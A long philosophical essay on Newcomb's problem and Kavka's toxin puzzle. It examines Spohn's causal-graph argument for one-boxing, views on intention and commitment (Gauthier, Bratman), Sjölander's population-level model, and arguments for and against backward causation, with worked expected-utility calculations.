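He supports the definition with a theorem that the reduced graph is exactly the one that fits the probabilities of the remaining variables, as long as the probabilities contain no accidental cancellations. An arrow in the reduced graph may therefore represent direct causation, or it may result from an intermediate step or a common cause that the graph omits. But if the reduced graph has no arrow between two variables, the larger graph has none either.

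The other ingredient is truncation, Pearl's name for the effect of do(B), which deletes the arrows into the act and the factor for the act's probability. Spohn describes this as a change from an observer, who may ask what caused the act, to an agent, who chooses it herself.

### Putting the agent's intention into the model

A model of someone who plans ahead needs variables for states of mind. Suppose Spohn has lost his glasses. The ideal plan is to look in the office if they are in the office and in the fridge if they are in the fridge, but he can't follow it because he doesn't know where they are. An agent can make her acts depend only on what she knows and wants at the time, so the model should contain those states and connect her acts to them.

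In what Spohn calls a reflexive decision model, each act has exactly one direct cause, an intention node. The model represents how things look to the agent when she decides. If she expects to decide the question again later, from her own point of view she has not decided it yet. One intention node is therefore enough, even though people can seem to decide the same thing twice, as when a woman sincerely promises to marry a man and, two weeks later, just as sincerely refuses.

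One intention node can cause several acts, as when someone settles on a whole plan at once, and it can precede an act by months. It can also have effects besides acts, and Spohn says his argument "stands and falls" with this possibility. The cerebroscope is imaginary, but people's faces and gestures often reveal their intentions before they act. In *Application for a Koselleck Projekt*, Spohn says that states of mind affect the natural world almost entirely through acts, whereas other people respond to them directly.

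Two further conditions connect the larger model to the choice. The first, labelled SK for self-knowledge, says that an agent who is deciding knows what state of mind she is in:

Pr(B\* = b₀) = 1, for some particular b₀

This condition comes from Eells, and it seems to lead back to two-boxing. If the agent is certain that she intends to take one box, then even in Spohn's graph the prediction is 99% likely to be "one box" whichever act she considers, so taking both is worth $1,000 more. There is also a technical problem if she always does what she intends, because taking both boxes then has probability zero, and the probability of a full box given that she takes both is undefined. Spohn noted this problem in a 2003 footnote and set it aside.

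The other condition, TR, avoids the return to two-boxing by locating the deliberation in a smaller model. The agent's actual decision situation is one value of B\*, so it is a part of the larger model. Yet the larger model also represents that same decision situation, and a part can't be identical with the whole. Spohn resolves this by saying that the decision situation is what remains when one removes B\* from the larger model. The agent's certainty about B\* goes with it, and so do the probabilities of her acts. TR stands for this "truncated reduction", and the steps are:

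1. Delete B\* and every arrow that touches it.
2. Draw an arrow from each cause of B\* to each of its effects other than acts.
3. Draw an arrow from each act that B\* caused to each of its other effects, even if the effect came before the act.

In the smaller model, no arrows point to the acts themselves, so Spohn preserves his principles that acts have no probabilities and no causes.

Apply these steps to Eells's graph. There, B\* affects nothing directly except the act, so no new arrow appears:

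B → M ← P ← X

Removing X as well leaves the standard graph, and two-boxing is better. In the graph where the intention causes the prediction, P is another effect of B\*, so step 3 supplies an arrow from the act to the prediction:

B → P → M, and B → M

Anyone who saw only this smaller graph would think that the act influences an earlier prediction. Spohn says he is not assuming backward causation, which he considers absurd here. He calls the new arrow a "shadow arrow". It indicates that B and P have a common cause, which the smaller graph omits. One-boxing now has the higher conditional expected utility.

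### The direction of the arrow

Step 3 departs from the ordinary method for removing a common cause, in which the arrow runs from the earlier effect to the later one. In 2003, Spohn called this departure "my stipulation" and identified it as the crucial step in his argument.

Suppose an observer thinks the agent equally likely to decide on one box or on both. The agent always does what she decided, and the being reads her decision correctly 99% of the time. Once B\* is gone, these are the probabilities of the four combinations of act and prediction:

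| | Predicted: one box | Predicted: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Takes both boxes | 0.005 | 0.495 |

There are two ways to factor them:

- with an arrow from P to B: Pr(p) × Pr(b | p)
- with an arrow from B to P: Pr(b) × Pr(p | b)

Both factorisations give the same table. For example, the top left entry is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 either way, so we cannot tell from the probabilities which arrow is right. But truncation deletes whichever factor gives the probability of the act, so it affects the two factorisations differently.

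If the arrow follows the order of time, from P to B, truncation deletes Pr(b | p) and leaves Pr(p). The box is then full with probability 0.5 whatever the agent does:

- one-boxing: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000
- two-boxing: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000

If the arrow runs from B to P, truncation deletes Pr(b) and leaves Pr(p | b):

- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

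Replacing 0.5 with another probability would change the first pair of figures but not the $1,000 difference between them. The recommendation therefore depends on the direction of an arrow that, by Spohn's own account, does not represent causation.

Spohn maintains that he had no choice about the direction of the arrow. Suppose an agent's decision leaves a trace in her brain, and a machine reads the trace either an hour before she acts or an hour after. In both cases the act has no influence on the reading, and the full graph is act ← decision → reading. If the reading is late, the ordinary method of reduction draws an arrow from the act to the reading, which survives truncation. If the reading is early, the method draws the arrow into the act, and truncation deletes it. An agent who would win a prize for the right reading should then take the prize into account if the machine runs late and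 ignore it if the machine runs early. Spohn objects that the time of the reading makes no difference to the causal structure, so it should not change whether she takes the prize into account. He concludes that the arrow should always start from the act, because otherwise the smaller graph loses the information about the common cause.

He is right that the two readings call for the same treatment, but they would also be treated alike if every such arrow ran *into* the act. Truncation would then delete all of them, and the agent would ignore the prize in both cases. Applying do(B) to the full graph before removing anything gives the same result. If something outside the agent sets her act, the act carries no information about her decision, and the probability of the reading stays the same whether the machine runs early or late. On this view, the ordinary method gets the early reading right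 and the late one wrong. The mistake comes from omitting a common cause, which is known to make a graph a poor guide to the effects of an intervention. Spohn himself mentions that the standard theory guarantees its conditions only for graphs that include every common cause. A two-boxer could accept everything he says about timing and still draw the opposite conclusion.

The argument therefore needs a further reason for keeping the information about the common cause, which Spohn gives in his 2003 paper. He writes that an agent can maximise the expected utility of her decision or that of her act, and that when she cannot do both, only maximising the utility of the decision is rational. The arrow runs from B to P so that the smaller model still gives this result.

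This makes the reduction much less important to the case for one-boxing than it first appears. Anyone who agrees that the agent should evaluate her decision can get the same expected payoffs directly from the full graph, $990,000 under do(B\* = one box) and $11,000 under do(B\* = both boxes). Those who think she should evaluate her act will reject the stipulation. The formal work shows that a model without B\* can consistently represent the value of the decision, but it gives no independent reason to evaluate the decision rather than the act.

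The toxin puzzle gives some support to the idea that the decision is what matters, because the scientist explicitly pays for the decision. An agent who evaluates only the act can never earn the money. But even here, in a dialogue in the 2003 paper, Spohn's spokesman concedes that a person who refuses the toxin at noon is also maximising conditional expected utility. "We only differ in structuring the decision situation," the spokesman says, though he still thinks the early decision is the better one.

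Another objection is that causal decision theorists treat a choice as an intervention, which has no causes within the model, so the act and the prediction can't have a common cause. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus consider this objection for games with several players in *Dependency Equilibria*. The paper is about a kind of equilibrium, which Spohn introduced in 2003, in which each player maximises conditional expected utility while the players' choices may be correlated. It allows cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma. Their reply to the objection is that decision theory itself explains acts by the agent's beliefs and desires, so these states can be among the common causes. This is a good defence of including B\* in the graph, but a theorist can include B\* and still evaluate the act.

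### Models with several decisions

Spohn applies the usual decision rule to his reduced model of Newcomb's problem, which contains one act. The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, using the probabilities that remain after truncation. He needs a more general rule when an agent makes several decisions at different times. In 2012 he wrote that he did not know what that rule was and thought nobody else did either.

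One candidate is *sophisticated choice*, in which the agent works out what she will find best at the last decision, predicts that she will choose it, and reasons back to the present. Another is *resolute choice*, in which she settles on a plan now and carries it out. Spohn describes a procedure that works backwards like sophisticated choice but lets one decision settle several later acts, as resolute choice does. He had already doubted in 2003 that sophisticated choice was adequate in general, because an agent's beliefs and desires can change between decisions in complicated ways.

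Such changes raise the question of whose point of view should count. A person who expects to forget something or become addicted has reason to trust her later judgement less than her present one. In *Reflective choice*, Spohn (2025) proposes a rule in which the agent also assesses how favourable such changes of mind would be. His examples in the project application are learning, which usually improves a person's point of view, and brainwashing, which worsens it. This does not change his treatment of Newcomb's problem or the toxin puzzle, each of which he represents with a single decision and a single act.

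### The act or the intention as the option

The disagreement with standard CDT comes from both the causal model and the option variable, not from the rule, which is the usual one. The table below applies the same formula to each graph, first with the act as the option and then with the intention, assuming that the agent carries out her intention and the being is 99% accurate.

| | Option variable: B | Option variable: B\* |
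|---|---|---|
| An earlier state X causes B\* and P | Both boxes, by $1,000 | Both boxes, by $1,000 |
| B\* causes B and P | Both boxes, by $1,000 | One box, by $979,000 |

One-boxing has the higher expected utility only when the intention influences the prediction *and* the agent treats the intention as what she is choosing. In Eells's graph, evaluating the intention instead of the act makes no difference, because an intervention on B\* cuts the arrow from X and does not change the prediction. In Spohn's graph, the intention does influence the prediction, but evaluating the act still favours two-boxing, because an intervention on B cuts the arrow from B\* and so leaves the prediction unchanged.

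The change of model is a factual claim about how the being makes its predictions, and a two-boxer could accept it after learning more about the being. The change of option is harder to notice, because Spohn's reduced graph still has B as its action variable, and he regards the graphs with and without the intention as representing the same decision. But B has an arrow to the prediction in the reduced graph only because it has taken over an effect of B\*. A causal decision theorist could grant that forming the intention to take one box was the best thing the agent could have done, and still advise her to take both boxes now. Anyone who rejects this advice would have to hold that the agent has already decided by the time she reaches the boxes and has nothing left to choose.

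## Whether the choice can be made before the prediction

The intention to take one box can earn the million only if the agent has it while the being can still respond to it. Spohn's argument therefore depends on four claims:

1. The state of mind that determines the act exists before the prediction.
2. The being bases its prediction on that state.
3. The agent can bring the state about by deliberating.
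4. She does not reopen the question when she reaches the boxes.

In the toxin puzzle, you hear the offer in advance and a scanner reads your intention at midnight, so counterparts of the first two hold by stipulation. The usual version of Newcomb's problem doesn't guarantee any of the four.

### A commitment nobody has thought about

Spohn argues that someone who first hears about the boxes after the being has filled them may have been committed to taking one box all along, and may discover this by deliberating. People believe that there are no polar bears in Africa before they ever consider the question. Similarly, he thinks, reflection often reveals that one has already decided. The being could detect the commitment by observing how consistently rational she is. Spohn grants that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem, but he insists that it is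 the only weak part.

Spohn's comparison with polar bears doesn't help him much. The belief about polar bears follows easily from other things people know, and an hour's thought would not change it. But people who have thought about Newcomb's problem for years still disagree about it, and Spohn himself was a convinced two-boxer for decades. Suppose a predictor had examined him in 1980. If it had found a commitment to two boxes, his later reflection changed that commitment and did not merely reveal it. The alternative is that he was already committed to one box while sincerely believing the opposite, which is much harder to accept.

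Even if people have such hidden commitments, someone deliberating at the boxes either discovers a commitment without creating it or creates one too late for the being to detect. Spohn answers that a person is decided early "simply by being rational". Perhaps a perfectly rational person would have had the commitment when the being examined her, but someone who lacked it then cannot acquire it in time by learning this.

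### Decisions as long processes

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, offer Spohn a "friendly amendment". They set Newcomb's problem in a game show, where an oracle called Cassandra interviews the contestants beforehand and predicts their choices with 99% accuracy. On their view, a decision is a process that runs from the interview until the contestant takes the boxes, and its first stage is the common cause in Spohn's graph. A rational person's beliefs, desires and choices have to fit together over time, so her final choice is not independent of what Cassandra learned about her. She may change her mind several times after the interview, but Cassandra can foresee those changes.

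They compare this to a golf swing. Instructors insist on a good follow-through. It can't affect the ball, which has already left the club, but a swing that is going to lack one is usually bad from the start. A golfer with a sore shoulder might reason that, once she has hit the ball, following through can only hurt her. But if she plans to stop at that point, she will hit one bad shot after another.

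The analogy works because a golfer physically can't separate hitting the ball from following through. If she could hit the ball perfectly and then freely decide whether to follow through, she should skip the follow-through to spare her shoulder. The dispute is over whether a contestant can separate the interview from the choice in this way.

Splitting Spohn's intention node into two stages makes the difficulty easier to see. Let B\*₁ be the contestant's state at the interview and B\*₂ her state at the boxes:

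P ← B\*₁ → B\*₂ → B

If the agent can set the earlier stage, B\*₁, and the later stages follow from it, one-boxing is better, as in Spohn's original graph. If she can set only the later stage, B\*₂, doing so doesn't change the prediction, and two-boxing is better. Describing the two stages as a single process doesn't determine which of them she can still set.

Viger and colleagues accept that a contestant facing the boxes can no longer influence Cassandra. They say her final choice "reveals her nature" but does not put the million in the box. They deny that this makes their theory evidence-based, because the evidence points to a real causal link. But that link runs from her earlier state to both the box and the choice. It gives her final choice no influence over the box, and CDT ranks options by their influence.

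Two of their variations raise the same issue. They agree that if the contestant falls ill just before the show and a friend whom Cassandra has never met plays instead, the friend should take both boxes. Yet the contestant would have had no more influence over the boxes' contents than her friend has. The only difference is that the contestant's choice would have been evidence about them. In the other variation, lifting the lid of the $1,000 box usually opens a trap door through which the million falls. They think Newcomb's problem is closer to this game than two-boxers suppose. But taking the $1,000 in this game causes the loss of the million, so ordinary CDT already recommends leaving the $1,000.

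### What the being would have to read

The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, rejects the accounts of early decision given by Spohn and by Viger and colleagues because they contradict the common-sense view that people can give up a long-held opinion. In his version of the problem, the being examines participants in one room and fills the boxes. The participants then go to a second room, where they have paper, pencils and plenty of time. They may have considered the question before, but they are free to reconsider it and reach a different conclusion. Neal means "free" in the ordinary sense, which does not require an undetermined will.

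Neal cares about the time for thought because deliberation before the being fills the boxes might influence the prediction, in which case EDT and CDT need not disagree. For the same reason, he dismisses a suggestion by Peter Slezak that would give Spohn an early deciding state. Slezak's predictor would use brain activity that an electroencephalogram (EEG) can detect 350 to 400 milliseconds before a person becomes aware of deciding. Neal thinks it ridiculous to leave the agent less than half a second between the prediction and the choice.

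Viger and colleagues can reply that a good enough predictor also foresees reconsideration. Neal's conditions allow for this, because he stipulates that nothing a participant knows about her deliberation, including an initial inclination to take one box, should change her estimate of the being's accuracy given her final choice. So a participant who arrives committed to one box and then takes both should be 99% sure that the being foresaw the switch.

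This protects the being's record, but it creates a problem for Spohn. A being that foresees such switches must be responding to whatever determines how her later deliberation will end, not just to her early commitment. If it read only the commitment, people who committed to one box and then switched would usually leave with $1,001,000, and each would count as an error. Such a being could be right 99% of the time only if hardly anyone switched.

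Spohn treats the toxin puzzle as the same kind of case, but the scanner in that puzzle only has to detect what you intend at midnight. Its report is still true if you later change your mind. The being in Newcomb's problem has to predict an act, so a change of mind that it didn't foresee makes its prediction wrong.

### Intending what one will have no reason to do

Even an agent who hears about the boxes in advance may be unable to form the intention to take only one. Kavka argues that an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act itself. In his toxin puzzle, a person is offered a million dollars for intending to drink a toxin but has no reason to drink it. People cannot believe something just because believing it would benefit them, and in his view the same is true of intending.

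Kavka rules out the obvious ways around this. If you plan to form the intention to drink and drop it after midnight, you only intend to have the intention. You could try to give yourself a reason to drink, for instance by hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't, but the contract forbids such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. You also can't rely on evidence, as in Newcomb's problem, that earlier winners were the people who drank, because either you are the first person to receive the offer or past winners drank less often than past losers. Kavka makes an exception only for people who take pride in never breaking a promise to themselves.

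An agent who expects to face Newcomb's problem is in a similar position. Before the prediction, she has strong reason to intend to take one box. But if she accepts CDT and expects to apply it again when she chooses, she expects to conclude that taking both boxes is better by $1,000. If Kavka is right, she can't sincerely intend to take only one box while she expects to reason this way.

The article *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* names David Gauthier and Edward McClennen as the most prominent philosophers who reject Kavka's conclusion. Gauthier (1994) begins *Assure and Threaten* with an example about two farmers, which he adapts from Hume. Your neighbour's crops ripen a week after yours. He will help with your harvest only if you sincerely assure him that you will help with his, and you are a poor liar. By the time his crops are ripe, you will already have had his help and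 will be about to retire to Florida. If you choose each act only for its consequences from then on, you will not help him. You know this now, so you cannot give the assurance, and both of you harvest alone.

Gauthier concludes that this way of deliberating is mistaken. He assesses the commitment and the act that carries it out together, as one course of action. When the time comes to act, a rational agent considers only the acts compatible with her commitment, provided that keeping it leaves her better off than if she had never made it. A million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither, so you should drink the toxin. Because you know you should, you can intend to.

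Gauthier offers a comparison for those who find this mad. Suppose you could win the million by spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin in the morning. Most people would accept. Making up your mind to drink achieves the same result without the uncomfortable night, so Gauthier thinks it must be rational too. An opponent can agree that making up your mind would be best, if you could do it, and still deny that drinking is rational. Unlike the straps, a resolution still leaves you to decide in the morning whether to drink.

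Gauthier's test also favours one-boxing for an agent who can commit herself before the prediction, because she can expect to be far better off keeping the commitment than if she had never made it and had taken both boxes. The result changes if she can look inside the opaque box before choosing. If she sees $1 million, she is better off for having committed herself, so she leaves the $1,000. If she sees an empty box, keeping the commitment would leave her with nothing, so the proviso releases her and she takes the $1,000. Viger and colleagues call someone who behaves like this a "cooperative responder". Either prediction Cassandra makes about such an agent will be right, so the agent's character no longer determines what she wins.

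A causal decision theorist can't use Gauthier's argument without changing the decision rule. When she faces the toxin, she can agree with Gauthier about the available acts and the probability of every outcome and still conclude that she shouldn't drink, whereas Gauthier thinks she should. Fumagalli points out that people who deny that such intentions are rational commonly assume that an agent must maximise her payoffs from each choice onwards. Gauthier rejects that assumption, while someone who applies CDT afresh at each choice accepts it.

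### Plans and reconsideration

Michael Bratman defends a more modest role for earlier intentions. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999), he explains that people have too little time and attention to keep working out from scratch what to do, and that they need to predict their own behaviour to coordinate it with other people's. Both facts give them reason to settle some matters in advance and then treat them as settled.

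This is a good reason not to reopen most plans, but it does not obviously extend to a plan the agent is already reconsidering. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, emphasises cases where people keep to a plan out of habit, without deliberating about whether to reconsider it. He also limits his account to avoid "rule-worship", the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's criticism of people who follow a generally useful rule even when they can see that breaking it would be better. A participant in Neal's second room has paper and a pencil, and she has nothing else to do. Reconsidering takes her very little effort, and by CDT's calculation it is worth $1,000.

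Bratman's solution to the toxin puzzle, which Hinchman (2017) endorses in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, appeals to the regret an agent can expect to feel later. Someone who plans to stop after one drink may want a second when the time comes, but if she expects to regret it in the morning, she has reason to keep to her plan. After drinking the toxin, by contrast, you would look back on a day's illness that gained you nothing, since the money was already in the bank. You should therefore expect to abandon a plan to drink the toxin. Bratman and Gauthier disagree about how to resolve the puzzle.

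This test's implications for Newcomb's problem are less clear. A one-boxer who has won the million will regret leaving the $1,000 if she thinks the million would have been there anyway, but not if she thinks, as Viger and colleagues do, that the box would have been empty had she taken both. So we cannot use regret to decide the case until we know which counterfactual is true.

One reader of Spohn's paper objected more bluntly in an online discussion that people can't make decisions in advance, because the actual decision always takes place in the present. The reader argued that an earlier "commitment" is only a recommendation from one's past self, like advice from a close friend. Others replied that people plainly do carry out earlier decisions against their inclinations. One described resting partway through a planned 100 miles until the tiredness eased, then returning to the original plan.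 Another pointed out that a computer program could store a choice and execute it later. The objector allowed that an AI might be able to bind itself like this, but doubted that humans can, because people often sincerely resolve to wash the dishes tomorrow and then don't.

Human resolutions are not as weak as the objection implies, since many people do wash the dishes they resolved to wash. They still have a reason to wash them the next day, and anyone who fails to is being lazy. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the agent should abandon her resolution according to her own theory of rational choice. Spohn avoids this conflict by saying that an agent who expects to decide again has not yet decided. That may be true of her state of mind before the prediction, but she could still decide again later without having expected to.

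### Committing, discovering and choosing

People who say that an agent should "be a one-boxer" may have three different things in mind, and CDT treats each of them differently.

Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that the agent should *commit* to one box before the prediction if she can. He means a binding commitment, which turns her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making a decision. Suppose she can put a lock on the transparent box, and the being will take the lock into account with its usual 99% accuracy. She can expect $990,000 with the lock but only $11,000 without it, because she will then take both boxes. Under CDT, she should therefore pay up to $979,000 for the lock, because at this stage her act influences the prediction.

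She may instead discover at the boxes that she has for years been committed to taking only one box. This is good news, since it makes her more confident that the million is there. But she cannot choose to have been committed, just as the son in Nozick's example cannot choose his father.

Or she may still have to choose. Reconsidering and taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more than keeping to one. If discovering her commitment has raised the probability of a full box from 0.5 to 0.99, the value of each option rises by $490,000 and the difference between them stays the same. CDT thus favours reconsidering even when she is nearly certain that she was committed and that the being knew it. If she had bought the lock earlier, she would now pay any amount under $1,000 to have it removed. This is consistent, because the lock could influence the prediction when she bought it but no longer can.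 But if she had foreseen that someone would offer to remove the lock, it would not have bound her.

### Choosing a theory for a population

An agent who would pay $979,000 to stop herself from following CDT at the boxes may wonder whether she should follow CDT at all. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, gives a precise version of this question by making the agent's decision theory a variable. Call it T. It influences both what she does and what the being predicts, perhaps because her theory affects her eye movements, body language or brain activity:

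M ← B ← T → P → M

The model also includes traits such as age, sex and education, which may influence the theory, the act and the prediction. Apart from these, the graph has the same shape as Spohn's, with the theory in place of the intention.

Sjölander takes the point of view of a policy-maker who could get everyone to follow a particular theory, for example through education. She wants to know which theory would give people the highest average payoff:

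W(t) = $1,000 × Pr(B = both | do(T = t)) + $1,000,000 × Pr(P = one | do(T = t))

People who follow CDT take both boxes even in this model, because the act still has no influence on the prediction. People who follow EDT take one box, provided the being is accurate enough. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-box prediction would rise if the policy-maker switched everyone from EDT to CDT. The switch would gain each person $1,000 from the transparent box and cost them $1,000,000 × Δ on average from the opaque one. CDT therefore earns more only if

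Δ < 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001

If the being's predictions follow the theory with 99% accuracy, Δ is 0.98 and an EDT agent earns $979,000 more than a CDT agent. If the theory has no effect on the prediction, Δ is zero and the CDT agent earns $1,000 more. The threshold is the same as for Spohn's intention because the calculation is the same.

A being can have an excellent record even if Δ is zero. Suppose it looks only at people's education and predicts that philosophers will take both boxes and everyone else will take one. If that is how people currently behave, it will nearly always be right. Now suppose a campaign converts all the philosophers to EDT. They start taking one box, but the being still predicts that they will take both and leaves their boxes empty, so each of them loses $1,000. The policy-maker can learn from the being's past accuracy how choices and predictions currently go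 together, but to choose a theory she has to know how the predictions would change if she changed the way people decide.

The best theory might also tell people to choose at random. Suppose it has them take both boxes with probability p, and the being then predicts that they will take both with probability p². Always taking one box earns $1,000,000. Taking both boxes with a probability of 1 in 2,000 raises the average by 25 cents, because the extra $1,000 adds 50 cents on average and the risk of finding the million-dollar box empty subtracts 25 cents.

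This standard ranks theories by what would happen if people had already adopted them when the being made its prediction. It therefore assumes the same early influence as Spohn's argument. An agent at the boxes can't change which theory she held then, and adopting a different one now would not change what is in the box. She is choosing between acts, and the formula for W does not rank acts for someone in her position. Gauthier would object that a theory is defective if its followers do better by abandoning it, and functional decision theory uses a similar idea to rank acts.

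The policy-maker herself can follow CDT throughout. When Δ is large, teaching people EDT causes them to receive more money, so CDT recommends teaching it. If she then had to play the game, CDT would recommend taking both boxes, and she would probably receive $1,000.

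## Backward causation: when the choice causes the prediction

In backward causation, an effect happens before its cause. If this occurs in Newcomb's problem, an agent standing at the boxes can still influence the prediction, even without an earlier intention or commitment.

Such influence would not change the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001) distinguishes making the past different from what it was, which is impossible, from helping to make it what it was. Ordinary causes likewise help to make the future what it will be without replacing one future with another. If taking one box caused the prediction, the million would already be in the box when the agent reached for it. The being would have put it there because of what she was going to do.

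### The same rule with a different graph

The graph now has an arrow from the act to the prediction:

B → P → M, and B → M

No arrow points into the choice B, so do(B) deletes no arrows from the graph. If the being is 99% accurate, one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. The dominance argument no longer applies, because the contents of the opaque box depend causally on the choice. CDT therefore recommends taking one box, and Spohn writes that nobody has ever doubted this. Only the causal model has changed from the standard treatment, while the decision rule and the option variable are the same. Spohn's reduced graph has the same shape, but its arrow from B to the prediction P stands for an omitted common cause.

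An agent can be moved by this possibility without believing in it. Let c be her credence that the backward graph is right, and suppose she otherwise accepts the standard one. One-boxing gains her $979,000 if the backward graph is right and costs her $1,000 if it is not, so its expected advantage is

979,000c − 1,000(1 − c) = 980,000c − 1,000

This is positive when c is above 1/980, or about 0.001. Nozick avoided the issue by setting backward influence aside. Without that stipulation, a causal decision theorist who takes both boxes must be about 99.9% sure that her choice does not influence the past.

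A writer in the New Statesman (2025) had assumed that causes must come before their effects, but reconsidered after conversations with the philosopher Huw Price. The writer now thinks that quantum mechanics requires backward causation, or is at least compatible with it, and that Newcomb's paradox dissolves if backward causation is real. Compatibility is a much weaker claim, but if it led an agent to give even a 1% chance to their choice influencing the earlier prediction, that agent should take one box.

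### Whether perfect accuracy requires backward causation

In the online discussion of Spohn's theory, one participant argued that a perfect predictor's prediction has to be an effect of the choice. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. The problem says that the prediction always matches the choice.
2. A correct graph must preserve this match under do(B), whichever option the agent considers.
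3. Applying do(B) deletes every arrow into B, which destroys any match due to a cause of B.
4. The connection must therefore follow an arrow out of B, from the choice to the prediction.

The second step is doubtful. If a disposition fully determines what each agent does and the being reads dispositions without error, every prediction is correct even though nothing influences the past. Astronomers likewise predict eclipses very accurately without the eclipses causing their predictions. The match between prediction and choice disappears under do(B), but this does not conflict with the being's record. The record covers choices that people made because of their dispositions, whereas do(B) describes an act cut off from its usual causes.

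A perfect record does not imply that the prediction *would* match whatever the agent were to do. Someone could defend the second step by reading the problem as stipulating this stronger claim, but that would assume the dependence that the argument was meant to establish.

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, mention a related claim that a perfect predictor implies a time machine. They answer that Nozick asked only for high accuracy. In their view, one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. One-boxers assume that the predictor fixes Pr(p | b), the probability of each prediction given the choice, and that the agent then chooses. Two-boxers assume that the predictor fixes Pr(p), the probability of each prediction, and that the agent chooses independently of the prediction. The two assumptions conflict for almost any level of accuracy, so they call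 perfect prediction "a red herring".

Neal objects that in the two-boxer's game, as they describe it, the being has no skill at predicting, although this skill defines the problem. Their graphs contain only the choice and the prediction, with no common cause that could explain the skill.

Which graph is right depends on how the being achieves its accuracy. Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, surveyed the possible ways the being, which he called a "seer", could do this.

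| Why the seer succeeds | What the player should do |
|---|---|
| A hidden trapdoor removes the large prize if the player takes both boxes | Take one box |
| The choice causes the earlier prediction | Take one box |
| The seer learns from the player's choices in earlier rounds | Take one box, to influence later predictions |
| The seer hypnotises players into doing what he predicted | Take both boxes if possible, but the player is not free to |
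| The seer's psychology is infallible | Nothing is left to decide, because the player's character fixes the choice |
| The seer reads a character that the player can still shape | Seem to be a one-boxer, and take both boxes at the last minute if the seer can be fooled |
| Luck, or hypnosis or psychology that occasionally fails | Take both boxes |

CDT gives the same advice as Mackie in the first three cases, because taking both boxes in those cases causes the player to lose money. The last row is closest to the usual story of a being who is right 99% of the time, and in that case Mackie recommends taking both boxes. He thought what matters is "surely not probabilistic but causal dependence", and he called backward causation an "extravagant" assumption. He concluded that no conceivable situation satisfies everything people naturally read into the problem.

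### Schmidt's tiny observers

Schmidt (1998), in *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, describes a case that he thinks is physically possible and involves backward causation, without time machines or faster-than-light particles. In a deterministic world that obeys classical physics, you find two open boxes on your kitchen table. One contains a cheque for £1,000 and the other looks empty. According to a note, the second box holds a cheque too small to see, made out for £1,000,000 if the note's writers predicted that you would leave the £1,000 and for nothing if they predicted that you would take it. You have one minute to take the £1,000 cheque before it burns.

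The writers are "dwarfs", tiny even compared with the particles in your body. They track those particles much as astronomers track planets, and can predict human behaviour up to 24 hours ahead. They predict your choice and write the tiny cheque 24 hours before your minute runs out. They can also produce large objects, such as letters, by nudging particles very slightly, but the effects take at least 24 hours and one minute to develop, so the dwarfs can't tell you in time what they wrote.

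Thousands of people play. Everyone who leaves the £1,000 receives a million, and everyone who takes it finds the other cheque worth nothing. Schmidt argues that people who understood this would come to say that their choices influence what the dwarfs wrote the day before. They would leave the £1,000 *in order to* have the million written on the cheque, and people normally regard a means to an end as one of its causes.

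People would also hold one another responsible. In another version of the game, tiny robots kill a dwarf if they predict that the player will take the £1,000. Schmidt imagines a court that convicts a player who knows this and takes the money anyway. A dwarf engineer could say that an arrangement of particles caused both the killing and the player's act. People, who cannot follow the particles, would say that the player's greed led to the killing. Schmidt thinks the human description is right for human purposes. He grants that no matter or energy travels into the past, and that in other senses of "cause" the player causes nothing in the past.

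A two-boxer will say that the arrangement of particles is simply a common cause of the choice and the cheque. Schmidt replies that in a deterministic world any two events have a common cause in some earlier state of the universe, so this reasoning would rule out all causation. But Schmidt ignores how the earlier state produces the effect. When someone drops a glass and it breaks, the earlier state causes the breakage by causing the drop. In Schmidt's story, the particles lead to the tiny cheque through the dwarfs' measurements, and the player's choice plays no part.

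His other arguments also assume much of what they are meant to show. A two-boxer denies that leaving the £1,000 is a means of getting the million. She can also deny that the greedy player killed anyone, while thinking badly of someone who was willing to kill.

In *Backward Causation, Isolation and the Pursuit of Justice*, Ćirković and Cvetićanin doubt that the dwarfs could make their predictions. Planets are predictable partly because other stars are so far away, but a person is constantly affected by nearby things, such as a bed or last night's dinner. In Newtonian physics, gravity acts instantly at any distance, so the dwarfs would need data from the whole universe. If no influence travels faster than light, they need data only from within 24 light-hours, but data from the edge of that region take the full 24 hours to arrive, leaving no time for calculation. In his appendix, Schmidt cites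 his own result that sufficiently accurate *local* measurements are enough in a Newtonian world of point particles. If that is right, it answers the Newtonian objection, but he had not yet shown that creatures like the dwarfs could exist.

Ćirković and Cvetićanin also extend the trial. The dwarf engineer predicts the jury's verdict and gives the prediction to the judge in a sealed envelope. If the jury convicts, the envelope will show that the verdict was as predictable as the player's act, and they think this would show that the player should have been acquitted. This argument proves too much, because the engineer could also predict the verdict in an ordinary murder trial. The engineer would have predicted an acquittal just as reliably, so the envelope doesn't support either verdict over the other.

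Neal says that Schmidt's story contains no backward causation in the ordinary sense. He also thinks Schmidt could easily have given the player more than a minute. If the argument depends on so short a limit, he adds, the paper refutes itself, since it must have taken longer than a minute to write.

Schmidt and his critics could agree about the motion of every particle in the story and still disagree about whether to draw an arrow from B to P. CDT's recommendation depends on that arrow, so whether CDT recommends leaving the £1,000 behind depends on what "cause" means.

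### The bilking argument

The philosopher Max Black published a general argument against backward causation in 1956. It became known as the bilking argument ("bilking" means cheating) because it involves waiting for the supposed effect and then preventing its cause. Suppose that taking one box causes the being to have predicted one box. Someone reads each prediction before choosing, and takes both boxes whenever the being has predicted one. If she succeeds, the prediction has occurred without its supposed cause. If she always fails, the prediction seems to cause her choice, which would be ordinary forward causation.

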